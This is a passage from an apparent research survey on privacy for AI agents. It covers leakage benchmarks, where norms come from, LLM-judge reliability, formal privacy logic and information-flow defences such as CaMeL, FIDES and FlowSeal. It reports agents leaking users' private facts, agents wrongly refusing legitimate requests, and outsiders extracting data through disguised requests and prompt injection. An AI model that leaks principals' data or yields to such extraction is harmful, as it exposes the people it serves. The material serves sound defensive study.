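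### Disclosure that follows disclosure

An agent in a group can also base what it reveals on what others have already revealed. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site modelled on Moltbook, where only AI agents may post. They put 2,533 agents on it for 25 simulated days and gave each one about 97 private facts about an invented owner. The agents, which ran on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, could read, search, vote and write in 124 communities. They produced about 111,000 posts and replies.

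Priyanshu and colleagues found that a reply leaked private information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. They conclude that disclosure is socially contagious. Their paper gives the ratio between the two rates as eight in most places, but as 5.1 in the introduction.

Imitation is plausible, but the topic of a thread could produce the same pattern. Leakage ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in the one for introductions. A leaking reply is therefore more likely to be in an introductions thread, where the next reply is also more likely to leak. Suppose that no agent imitates another, that about 5% of replies are in threads where each reply has a 16% chance of leaking, and that the rest are in threads where the chance is 1%. The overall rate would be 1.8%, as the researchers found, and a reply would leak about 8.1%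 of the time after a leaking reply and 1.7% after a clean one, a ratio of almost five. These proportions are invented, but they show that differences between topics could account for much of the reported effect. A better test of imitation would put the same agent in the same thread with and without the leaking reply.

The judge that detected leaks also received each post without its thread or community, so it could identify details from the owner's profile but not assess whether disclosing them suited the setting. Stating one's occupation in a forum for introductions, for example, may be appropriate if the owner has agreed to take part. The researchers therefore describe their violation counts as an upper bound. The most common disclosures were general identity details, such as a name or age, followed by employment, schedules and mental health.

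In a separate test, Priyanshu and colleagues froze the site and had one agent at a time use it. In most versions of the test, they first added posts that made disclosure look normal. They counted the posts and replies that leaked private information, both when the agent was instructed not to reveal it and when it wasn't.

- GPT-5 fell from 2,296 to 482, a reduction of 79%.
- GPT-5 mini fell from 2,889 to 2,194, a reduction of 24%.
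- GPT-4o fell from 2,624 to 2,102, a reduction of 20%.

These are counts, not rates, so part of any reduction could come from an agent writing less. Still, the large gap between GPT-5 and the other two models suggests that some models follow their owner's instruction much better than others when the posts around them conflict with it.

### When vague wording reveals more

Instructions can also backfire. In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) tested eight models on 352 scenarios in which agents coordinate everyday plans for their users. In 50 of these, two users' agents talk to each other. In one, the agents have to arrange a joint workout for a user with an irregular heartbeat and a user who is secretly training for an Ironman triathlon.

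With no privacy instructions, the agents leaked 14% to 29% of private items to another user's agent, depending on the model. The rate was 40% to 67% when a single user's agents coordinated among themselves, though many of those transfers never left the user's own team. Agents leaked less when they competed for something such as a job, disclosing 8% to 10% of their own user's private items. These baseline rates are probably somewhat high, because the prompt included instructions to be detailed and to share whatever was useful for the task.

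Wang and Jiang then told the agents what they must not share and gave them vaguer phrases to use instead, such as "has some health considerations". Outright disclosures fell sharply, and 77% to 93% of the items that agents had previously disclosed in full became hints or disappeared. But 10% to 20% of the items that agents had previously not mentioned appeared as hints. Total leakage rose between different users' agents, which had often left such items out before.

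The employee's assistant could make the same mistake. Given a list of approved phrases, it might tell the rota agent that she "has some health considerations" on Thursday mornings. Such phrases help only when an agent has to mention the subject, and here "not before one o'clock" would have been enough.

The increase also reflects inconsistent scoring. The benchmark lists these phrases as acceptable, but its judge is not given the list and can count the phrases as partial leaks. A friend planning a hike may need to know about "health considerations" to choose an easy route, but the employee's manager does not.

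Agents did much better when they had guidance about each recipient. In 28 scenarios, the agents' prompts stated how close each person was to the user and included a reminder to share less with more distant people. Each of the eight models complied at least 99% of the time.

### Withholding and task success

Most of these tests penalise an agent only for sharing too much. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) also counts wrongful refusals. In its simulations, a language model plays both people in a text conversation. One has private information, such as a bank account number, and the other asks for it. The scenarios vary in whether the activity requires the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it.

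The researchers also gave some holders memories that made them trusting or sceptical. The table shows, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, how many of 27 conversations ended with the holder sharing the item.

| Is the item needed? | Is the asker entitled to it? | No added personality | Trusting | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| No | Only in another setting | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 16 | 17 | 12 |
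| Yes | Yes | 27 | 27 | 22 |

Sharing is appropriate only in the last row. All but the trusting holders did worst when the need was real but the wrong person asked. In one scenario, a billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them. For the returning employee, the equivalent would be the rota agent asking for her diagnosis because her insurance claim can't proceed without it.

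Scepticism brought little benefit. Compared with holders without an added personality, sceptical ones made three more correct refusals in 81 conversations but wrongly refused 5 of 27 legitimate requests. An earlier abstract of the same work for ICML 2026, also titled *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, reported that protection and utility traded off in every variant tested. The later counts support this less clearly, because holders shared the item in all 27 legitimate cases with each of the four models tested, although wrongful disclosures ranged from 18 to 32 out of 81. Because each combination of item and situation had only three scenarios, and the models played people instead of assistants, these numbers are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for predicting rates.

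Other studies also find that generally pushing agents towards sharing or withholding has both wanted and unwanted effects. In *Loose Lips*, agents told to complete the task at all costs shared 17% more needed facts and 39% more private facts. Liu's instructions, designed to make an agent loyal to its owner, led to fewer breaches of duty, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

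Agents can disclose less private information without doing worse at the task if they choose better which facts to share. In *Loose Lips*, agents shared almost the same proportion of the needed facts with the privacy instruction as without it. Llama 3.1 70B shared more of the needed facts than either version of Qwen3 8B and disclosed fewer private ones, although the paper concludes that no model separated needed facts from private ones. In CONVERSE's travel tasks, Grok 3 completed 99% of the required parts of the plan and disclosed the private detail in 68% of attempts, while GPT-5 completed 97% and disclosed it in 89%. Among Liu's 17 models, Gemma 4 26B made the most deals and was one of the two that revealed the owner's limit least often. It still breached some duty to the owner in 18% of its deals, so a completed deal does not show that the agent represented its owner well.

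How much an agent loses by withholding information also depends on how a test defines the task. CONVERSE supplies a general version of every useful detail, so the assistant never needs to disclose the original. In Liu's negotiations, revealing the limit can only hurt the owner. PAC-Bench, which Park and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to ordinary cooperation. According to *Loose Lips*, PAC-Bench's two agents have different owners and must finish a joint task within 20 turns under explicit privacy constraints.

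MAGPIE is the most direct test of whether a deal sometimes requires disclosure, because its designers made private facts integral to the outcome. Juneja and colleagues report that agents tended to satisfy more of the task's requirements when they leaked more. But GPT-5 generally had the highest task scores and leaked least. Too few negotiations ended in agreement to show how much an agent must reveal to reach one.

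## Where the norms come from and what a leakage rate counts

Every test of what an agent discloses needs a list of who may learn what, and the result depends on who wrote the list. MAGPIE, for example, includes a chairman who expected a personal donation. A list based on his wishes would give the opposite result from one based on the norms of public office.

### Five sources

Suppose the people building a test must decide whether the returning employee's assistant may tell her colleagues about her four-hour limit. They could survey the public, look for a statute, follow the supermarket's policy or ask the employee. They could also rely on their own judgment or a language model's output.

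Surveys usually ask people to judge short scenarios that differ in one or more parameters. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*, describe a survey by Hassan and Bashir about heart monitors that transmit their readings. Respondents' judgments depended heavily on whether the recipient was a clinician, relative, manufacturer or insurer. But people don't always approve of the flows they accept in a survey. In interviews that Chanenson and Chetty presented at the same symposium, most high school students were comfortable with school software that collects academic data. They often had no choice about using it, so some may only have got used to it.

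GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist take their norms from statutes, testing models against laws such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. *Position: Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) discusses both. Statutes give definite answers where they apply, but they don't settle whether many everyday flows are appropriate. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

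An organisation's policy can settle more cases. In PiSAs, Gupta and colleagues wrote decision rules for each of nine kinds of task and marked a fact as appropriate if the decision depended on it. Under the rules for hospital discharge, an unstable patient stays in hospital, so the doctor's report of instability is the only appropriate fact. If the patient is stable, the physiotherapist's report on walking and the social worker's report on help at home also become appropriate. The weakness of this method is that a policy reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. If a supermarket's policy let managers see every diagnosis, an agent could follow it perfectly and still share information inappropriately.

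In many benchmarks, a language model writes the labels and people then check them. In *AgentCIScope*, a model marked each item as protected or public. A human annotator disagreed that a bank manager should learn what a withdrawal was for, and thought it appropriate for hotel staff to learn some of a guest's preferences because this would improve their service. For *CI-Work* (2026), annotators made 600 judgements about workplace information and agreed with the model's labels 82.5% to 95% of the time. All of them had completed corporate privacy training, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the public would accept.

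### Predicting one person's decisions

General norms poorly predict what a particular person will allow. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) used two existing surveys, one about home voice assistants and one about student records. They held back ten answers from each of 802 participants and had models predict those answers.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted approvals that were correct with the share of actual approvals that the model predicted. On the voice assistant survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1% when it relied on its own knowledge of privacy norms. It scored 58.4% when given a summary of the norms found in that survey, and 79.0% when given 60 of the person's earlier answers.

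The researchers then built a system called ARIEL, which tries to infer new decisions from old ones by logical entailment. One decision entails another if a person who made the first would have to make the second to be consistent. ARIEL works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the possible values of each parameter except the subject. For example, it ranks information from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted.
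2. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The model places the two differing values on the ranking.
3. An earlier approval carries over if the new value ranks the same or lower. An earlier refusal carries over if the new value ranks the same or higher.
4. If the earlier decisions point both ways, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or no earlier decision applies, ARIEL asks the user.

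If the employee once let her assistant tell her manager the time and place of a dental appointment, ARIEL could infer that the assistant may also tell the manager just the time of another one. If she refused to let the personnel officer know about her medication, ARIEL could infer that a colleague she trusts less should not know either.

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL reduced errors by up to 40.6%. This figure comes from GPT-5 on the student records, where the score for approvals rose from 74.4% to 84.8%. However, ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests and would have referred the rest to the user, while the comparison method answered 2,961. On the same 1,603 requests, a plain prompt containing the person's earlier answers scored 82.0%, so ARIEL's error rate was only about 16% lower than the plain prompt's. On the voice assistant survey, the three large models did almost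 as well with the plain prompt as with ARIEL on the requests ARIEL answered. ARIEL's main strength is therefore recognising when to ask, although referring 47% of requests to the user would be tiresome.

Some of the remaining errors had no technical fix because people contradict themselves. One participant refused to share bank details for making transactions but approved sharing them for no stated purpose. A person's preferences also have limited authority over information about other people. For example, the employee's sister might object to others reading her letters even if the employee doesn't.

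### How far people disagree

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were, with about 55 ratings per text. Their overall agreement was 0.39, where 1 would be complete agreement, and the average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.54.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge agents' messages. Each annotator read a scenario and two possible messages, then marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time.

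These two percentages look alike but mean different things, because people who guess will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages. Two people marking that share at random would agree on about 72% of messages (0.165² + 0.835²). Actual agreement was only slightly higher, and kappa was 0.12. Annotators marked leaks in more than half of the messages, so chance agreement was about 51%, and kappa was 0.56. They therefore agreed moderately well about what should stay private, but barely more than chance about what a message needed to include. This is a problem for any benchmark that reports both leakage and utility, though Tamber and colleagues note that their annotators did not see all the material the agent had read.

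### The objection that these are not norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that benchmark builders borrow the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They compared nine works, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CI-Bench, with four of its central claims:

- **Privacy is appropriate flow**, not secrecy or data minimisation. Only CI-Bench took this view.
- **The norms of a social context determine what is appropriate.** All nine used something else in place of norms, such as statutes or people's preferences.
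- **A flow has five parameters.** Seven of the nine specified them all.
- **Norms themselves need ethical assessment.** None of the nine attempted it.

Preferences differ from norms because a norm, such as the duty to report certain diseases, can serve everyone while going against what some individuals want. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise how these works use the word "context". Most use it to mean the details of one task, such as booking a trip, and leave out the purposes of the wider social setting. Without those purposes, there is little basis for settling a disputed case. They do not dismiss the nine works, but think these should be presented as tests of legal compliance, preferences or data minimisation.

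PrivacyAlign contains the best available reply, although it does not cite the critique. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is, because violations depend on social expectations. If so, the judgements of several hundred people are evidence about the norms themselves. The researchers accept that norms may legitimately differ between groups and that their English-speaking annotators do not represent the world. Similarly, *CI-Work* describes privacy norms as a distribution, not a single truth. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests computer-use agents, advises users to adapt its labels to their own population.

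This reply works well for the clearest cases. Few people would want an assistant to tell its user's manager about a lymphoma diagnosis, and the purposes of medicine support the same conclusion. It works less well where people disagree, or where most of them accept something unfair. Nissenbaum, quoted by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, warns that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". A larger survey would measure such a norm more precisely but would not show whether it should be kept.

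### Nissenbaum's test for a norm

Nissenbaum's decision heuristic addresses that question by comparing the established flow with the new one, weighing interests, wider values and the purposes of the context in turn (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*; Shvartzshnaider and Duddu).

Suppose the supermarket stops asking staff when they are free and instead has their assistants send the rota agent a live feed of their available hours. This departs from the norm that staff answer when asked. The three levels of the test might give these results:

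| Level | In favour of the feed | Against the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | The store fills shifts faster, and staff answer fewer questions. | The manager can see each change in the employee's treatment schedule. |
| Wider values | Everyone follows the same procedure. | People with a long illness reveal more than healthy colleagues. |
| Purposes of the context | Planning shifts requires knowing who is available. | Patients may skip appointments to keep their hours looking normal. |

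An evaluator might reject the live feed but accept one that shows only the next fortnight and updates weekly. Under this test, the evaluator can also favour a new practice over the old norm, whereas a benchmark with fixed labels would count the new practice as a leak.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts from universities, government and industry should deliberate about such changes. Benchmark builders could not do this for thousands of separate labels, but they could do it for the rules that generate them, and PiSAs has only nine sets of rules.

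### Whether agents require a new theory

The heuristic compares a new flow with an established one, but some flows that agents create have no obvious predecessor. Thirty experts discussed this problem, among others, during a three-day exercise in Valencia in March 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports that some wanted to discard contextual integrity because agents do not yet operate in a setting with well-defined norms, while others thought that the basic idea was sound but that researchers must apply it differently.

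The paper calls for new theoretical work in either case, because agents help shape the norms people use to judge them. For example, if most assistants began to give a medical reason for every absence, managers might come to expect one, and an employee whose assistant gave no reason would then stand out.

Contextual integrity had more support at the PrivaCI symposium in Illinois that June, where Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider were on the opening panel. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the discussion emphasised the theory's usefulness for studying agents, since it examines flows and community norms instead of relying on individual consent. Participants suggested that agents may need new ways to map flows and understand transmission principles, but they also repeatedly questioned whether the theory is enough for systems that move data across so many contexts.

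Two of the presentations proposed specific additions. Shore Ingber and Andalibi surveyed 598 people about inferences and predictions made by AI. Respondents found it more appropriate to share those about a person's present than about the distant future, a difference that the five parameters do not capture. Noah Apthorpe proposed combining contextual integrity with data minimisation. Under that combination, a company that manipulates users' expectations until a questionable flow seems normal would still have to show that it needs the data. A company that defines its needs very broadly may still violate people's expectations.

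These proposals add to the theory without replacing it. The case for discarding the theory is weak where an agent takes over an existing task, because the manager is no more entitled to know the employee's diagnosis when software writes the message. The case is stronger for arrangements with no close human equivalent, such as a memory that every colleague's agent can search.

### Whether the agent or its provider is a recipient

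Judging a flow requires knowing who received the information. When the employee's assistant reads the clinic's letter, it probably runs on a company's servers, and the company may keep a copy, even though the employee might say that nobody else has seen the letter. Participants in the PrivaCI panel pointed out that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting, whose interests they serve and where the data goes, but they did not settle who counts as the recipient.

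Register and colleagues separate the possibility that the AI system is a new kind of recipient from the possibility that it brings in a third party, such as the company that runs it. They also distinguish weak access, which means acquiring information, from strong access, which requires someone to perceive or understand it. A street camera has only weak access to information about the people it records, but a guard who watches the recording has strong access.

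Register and colleagues think that agents may have strong access relatively soon if it requires only understanding the meaning of the information. If it requires consciousness, they consider this less likely but not impossible. An agent with only weak access can still affect people's lives, for example by using personal information to reject a job application. It can also pass the information to people who understand it.

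It is easier to decide whether the company is a recipient, because that does not depend on what the software understands. If the company stores the letter where its staff can read it, or uses it to select advertisements, it is reasonable to count the company as a recipient. The flow may still be appropriate if the company uses the letter only to carry out the employee's instructions. A benchmark that checks only outgoing messages would not record this flow, even if the company misused the letter.

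A description must also state the agent's role when the agent is the sender. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to descriptions that name "the agent" as sender without saying in what capacity it acts. An assistant that writes to the rota agent on the employee's behalf has a different role from one that the supermarket gives its staff, even if both run on the same model.

### Why leakage rates cannot be ranked

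On the simulated discussion site that Priyanshu and colleagues built, 1.8% of posts and replies leaked private information. In AgentLeak, 68.8% of traces had a leak in the messages between agents. These rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of posts and replies and the second is a share of traces.

| | Simulated discussion site | AgentLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.8% | 68.8% |
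| Unit | One post or reply | All messages between two agents during a task |
| What counts as a leak | At least one private detail about the agent's owner | At least one field the task did not need |
| Who could read it | Every agent on the site | Another agent in the same system |

The same behaviour can produce very different leakage rates depending on whether the rate counts posts or agents. The site's 2,533 agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies, or about 44 each. If each post or reply had an independent 1.8% chance of leaking, about 55% of agents (1 − 0.982⁴⁴) would leak at least once. The true share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster.

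The AgentLeak figure could be much lower if it counted individual fields instead of traces. A typical scenario has 26 fields that the task does not need. If each leaking trace exposed only one of them, about 2.6% of these fields would have leaked. If each exposed all 26, the rate would be 68.8%. The per-trace rate alone does not show where in this range the per-field rate falls.

Repeated runs have a similar effect. For peer-to-peer agents in PiSAs, an average of 19.0% of inappropriate facts leaked in at least one of three runs. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each run, about 6.8% would leak in a single run and 1.3% in at least two of the three. But if the same facts leaked every time, all three rates would be 19.0%. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) uses a different rule, in which three models vote on each answer and the researchers then apply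 thresholds across repeated trials.

A stricter allow-set raises the leakage rate without any change in what the agent does. For example, telling a hotel which kind of room the user prefers may count as a leak under one allow-set and as good service under another. In PiSAs, people who checked the labels for who may see a fact disagreed with 19.4% of them, so different labellers could have produced noticeably different rates.

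Benchmark builders also choose how difficult the cases are. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a simple agent had leaked. GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of their test cases, but that figure does not estimate how often it leaks in ordinary tasks. Priyanshu and colleagues report that violations by OpenAI models rose from 19.95% on CIMemories, which uses single prompts, to 45.3% in their social setting. Agents in the social setting could take up to 50 actions, so part of the increase may come from more opportunities to leak.

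### Errors by the judge

Most of these rates also depend on an LLM judge. False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. Suppose a judge misses 7% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean items, about the error rates found in AgentLeak's validation. If 1.8% of posts really leaked, this judge would report

0.93 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 98.2% ≈ 6.6%

and about three-quarters of the posts it flagged would be clean. If 68.8% of items leaked, it would report 65.5%, which is close to the truth. A judge that is adequate for one benchmark can therefore be useless for another.

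Builders usually validate a judge by comparing it with people, but raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is. *SkillPrivus* (2026) presents a tool that assesses how agent skills, which are add-on instructions for agents, use personal information. The tool agreed with human annotators 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (83.4%). However, almost everything the annotators assessed was appropriate, so a judge could often match them by approving everything. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was lower for the tool (0.35) than between people (0.48).

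*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) has a wider apparent gap in the opposite direction. Its judges matched human labels 82% to 87% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed only 39.5% of the time. This gap does not show that the judges were more reliable than people, because the annotators had to agree on three criteria at once, whereas the comparison with the judges used only one. On single criteria, the annotators agreed 57% to 66% of the time. The two comparisons also used different outputs, and the researchers warn against comparing the judge and annotator figures directly.

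Judges often disagree with one another too. Tamber and colleagues had four models judge the same messages and found an average kappa of 0.47 for leaks. Kappa rose to 0.71 when the judges could see how people had assessed two other responses to the same task. Some of this increase could come from giving all the judges the same hints. However, in a small check on 60 responses, human annotations also brought the judges closer to the researchers' own careful labels. Kappa with those labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when the judges saw annotations only for another response.

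A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of the question or the order of the possible answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that none of the nine works they reviewed controlled for both. They recommend asking the question in several ways and accepting a verdict only if most versions produce it.

Comparisons within a single benchmark avoid many of these problems, since every model is tested with the same cases, allow-set and judge. *Capable but Careless* therefore recommends using its leakage rates to compare models and types of failure, not to estimate harm to real users. Even then, a small difference between two models may disappear with another judge.

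## Writing flow norms as rules that software can enforce

Even when people agree on a flow norm, software can enforce it only if someone states it precisely enough to check each message against it. Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2006) showed how to do this in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, long before language models could act as agents. They wrote norms in temporal logic, which can express what has already happened and what must happen later. Ordinary access control specifies who may open a file, while their norms also cover whom the information is about, how it is sent, and what its subject and users do before and after it is sent. The logic could express privacy ideas from three US laws: HIPAA for health records, COPPA for children's data online, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial institutions.

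### Positive and negative norms

A positive norm permits a flow if some condition holds. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm permits a flow only if some condition holds. Under HIPAA, a therapist's notes generally need the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses them. A flow is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it violates no negative norm:

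acceptable = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

A flow that violates even one negative norm is forbidden, no matter how many other norms permit it. For example, the treatment norm permits a psychiatrist to send therapy notes to another doctor for treatment, but a negative norm forbids sending them without the patient's authorisation.

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) explain in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* that exceptions work differently for the two kinds of norm. An exception to a negative norm gives the sender another way to comply. For instance, therapists may use their own notes for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a positive norm adds a condition. For example, a hospital may report domestic violence only if it informs the victim.

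Many conditions depend on what happened before the transfer. A bank may share a customer's data with an outside company only if it has already offered the customer a chance to object and the customer has not objected. Other conditions require something to happen later. A hospital can list a patient in a coma in its directory without asking, but it must offer the patient a chance to object as soon as practicable. Some duties can be met at either time, and the slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* describe a clause in the financial law that allows notice before or after the sharing.

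### A rule for the diagnosis

In the return-to-work example, a rule for the employee's diagnosis could combine one norm of each kind:

- **Positive norm:** The clinic may send her diagnosis to her insurer to assess her claim.
- **Negative norm:** Her diagnosis may go to anyone other than the clinic and her own assistant only if she has consented to that recipient having it and has not withdrawn her consent.

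For an item that sender *s* sends to recipient *r*, the same rule in simple notation is:

P: clinic(*s*) ∧ insurer(*r*) ∧ type = diagnosis ∧ purpose = assess claim

N: (type = diagnosis ∧ outside(*r*)) → (¬withdrawn(*r*) **S** consented(*r*))

The symbols ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "if … then" and "not". The operator **S** means "since", and the clause that uses it is true if she consented at some point and has not withdrawn her consent since. The condition outside(*r*) is true of every recipient except the clinic and her assistant.

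Suppose she consented in November to the insurer having her diagnosis, and a separate positive norm lets the insurer confirm her return date to the supermarket for scheduling. The software checks every item in a message:

| Message | Item | Does a positive norm permit it? | Does it comply with the negative norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic to claims agent, for her claim: "Diagnosis: lymphoma." | Diagnosis | Yes | Yes, she consented in November |
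| Claims agent to rota agent, for scheduling: "Lymphoma claim: return confirmed for 11 January." | Return date | Yes | Yes, the norm covers only the diagnosis |
| The same message | Diagnosis | No | No, she never consented to the supermarket having it |

The clinic may send its message, but the claims agent may not send its own because one of the two items fails. If the software can edit messages, it could remove "Lymphoma claim" and send the rest.

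Suppose another norm requires the clinic to tell her within seven days whenever it sends her diagnosis to anyone. The software can record this duty when the message goes out but cannot yet determine whether the clinic will fulfil it. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes two standards from the 2006 work for such cases. An action complies weakly if it meets every present requirement. It complies strongly if the sender can also still meet the later ones. If some other rule barred the clinic from contacting her that week, sending the diagnosis would comply weakly but not strongly.

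### The health privacy rule as formulas

The 2006 work formalised only five clauses of HIPAA, as a demonstration. Lam and colleagues later formalised three sections in a simpler logic that could not express future obligations, and built a prototype that checked whether a transmission was lawful. DeYoung and colleagues then formalised all the parts of HIPAA's privacy rule that govern disclosures and the equivalent parts of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Their formalisation ran to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

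Written as formal rules, HIPAA has 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. It forbids any disclosure that no positive norm permits. The financial law has no explicit positive norms and permits whatever it does not forbid. Anyone who writes rules for agents has to choose between these defaults, and the choice matters most for flows that nobody anticipated. If no rule mentions a live feed of an employee's free hours, an agent would refuse to set one up under HIPAA's default but would go ahead under the financial law's.

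Formalising the laws also exposed a loophole. Under the financial law, an outside company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. But this limit applies only to companies that got the data directly from the bank, so the next company in the chain can pass it to anyone. DeYoung and colleagues proposed extending the limit to everyone holding data that originated at a bank. Rules for chains of agents likewise need to cover every agent that holds the data, however many times it has been passed on.

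Enforcing the formulas still requires human work. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses would need no human checking of individual disclosures, and that a trained non-expert could check another 30 with little effort. The remaining 37 would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. Every HIPAA clause depends on the type of information a message contains, which software in 2010 could rarely determine from free text. Language models do this much better, but they make mistakes.

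Other facts are not in the message. A hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime, but its records might not show whether the staff suspected one. The purpose of a message is often just as hard to establish. When the supermarket's rota agent asks for the employee's permitted hours, the request looks the same whether a manager is planning shifts or deciding on a promotion.

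Datta and colleagues deal with such gaps by letting each condition be true, false or unknown. Their program settles the conditions it can from the available records and returns the rest. It can also do this before an action takes place. For the clinic's message, it might confirm the roles and the consent and leave one condition, "purpose = assess claim", for a person to check. This works well in an audit but is harder to use with agents that send hundreds of messages an hour, because somebody has to check the remaining conditions or let the messages through with those conditions unresolved.

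### Labels that follow the data

The formulas assume that the software knows what each message contains. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and blocking transfers that the labels forbid. For the employee's assistant, it could work like this:

1. **Label the data at its source.** The clinic's letter gets a list of permitted readers: the employee, the clinic and the insurer. The calendar entry for her appointment permits only the employee and the clinic.
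2. **Carry the labels through the work.** Anything the assistant produces from both sources may go only to readers on both lists: {employee, clinic, insurer} ∩ {employee, clinic} = {employee, clinic}.
3. **Check the label before an outgoing call.** When the assistant tries to send the text to the rota agent, a program outside the language model looks for the supermarket on the list. The supermarket is not on it, so the program blocks the message.

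The language model cannot bypass the last step by giving reasons for sending, because the check only compares the recipient with a list.

Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, mainly protect agents against prompt injection, in which malicious text in an email or web page takes control of an agent. Both also attach labels to data that restrict where private data can go. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), one model writes a short program from the user's request without reading any untrusted data. Another model reads the emails and documents but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them before every tool call.

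CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Part of the gap arises because CaMeL plans in advance. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the clinic's letter requires, the model cannot write the program because it has not yet read the letter.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system whose planning model chooses one step at a time. FIDES can store the results of tool calls in labelled variables, so the planner can pass the clinic's letter from one tool to another without reading it. If the planner opens the letter, whatever it does next inherits the letter's label. To avoid this, the planner can have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the letter, such as whether it mentions a limit on working hours.

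Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control as the first advanced safeguard to adopt. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combined data and inferences across sessions. However, it only protects data inside the system. If the supermarket may read three separate facts about the employee's availability, the labels do not stop her manager from combining them.

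Labels also cannot determine which norms the software should enforce. Duddu points out in *Subtleties in Applying Contextual Integrity to Language Models* that information-flow control can enforce rules from contextual integrity but is often used for other purposes, such as minimising the amount of data shared.

### When everything becomes restricted

Conventional software can copy the return date from a form without copying the diagnosis or its label. A language model reads the whole letter as one text, and it is hard to establish which parts influenced a given sentence. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. This leads to what security researchers call label creep. Once the assistant has opened the clinic's letter, even "See you on Monday" can go only to the letter's permitted readers, so the assistant cannot send it to the supermarket.

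Siddiqui and colleagues try to reduce label creep by keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Even if this method worked perfectly, it would leave the harder problem of declassification, in which someone has to decide when a summary reveals little enough to drop its label. For example, "Not before one o'clock on Thursday" and "At the oncology clinic until one o'clock" come from the same calendar entry and inherit the same label, but the supermarket is allowed to receive only the first.

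Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, assign part of the decision to a separate language model. In their system, FlowSeal, the user or an automated process first registers sensitive records with their owner and permitted recipients. FlowSeal tracks which of these records the agent reads, and anything the agent derives from several records needs permission for all of them. A program intercepts every outgoing call, allowing messages to trusted recipients and blocking those to untrusted ones. For all other recipients, a checking model compares the message with the protected records the agent has read and returns "safe" or "blocked". If it blocks the message, the agent can ask the data's owner for consent.

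The checking model has no access to the conversation, so an outsider cannot influence it through what they say there. Shim and colleagues found that outsiders could often get around privacy instructions in an agent's prompt by disguising a request for information as ordinary shared work. Under three such attacks, the prompt-based defence that preserved the most utility leaked 13% to 55% of sensitive items, while FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3%. Across all eight attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for that prompt-based defence.

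Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an outside recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake or the owner consents. The proof assumes that every protected record has a label and that every message passes through the intercepting program. The guarantee also depends heavily on the checking model, as they found when they removed parts of the system. The leakage rates in the table are the shares of sensitive items that leaked under one of the attacks.

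| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker replaced by automatic approval | 24.9% | 79.4% |
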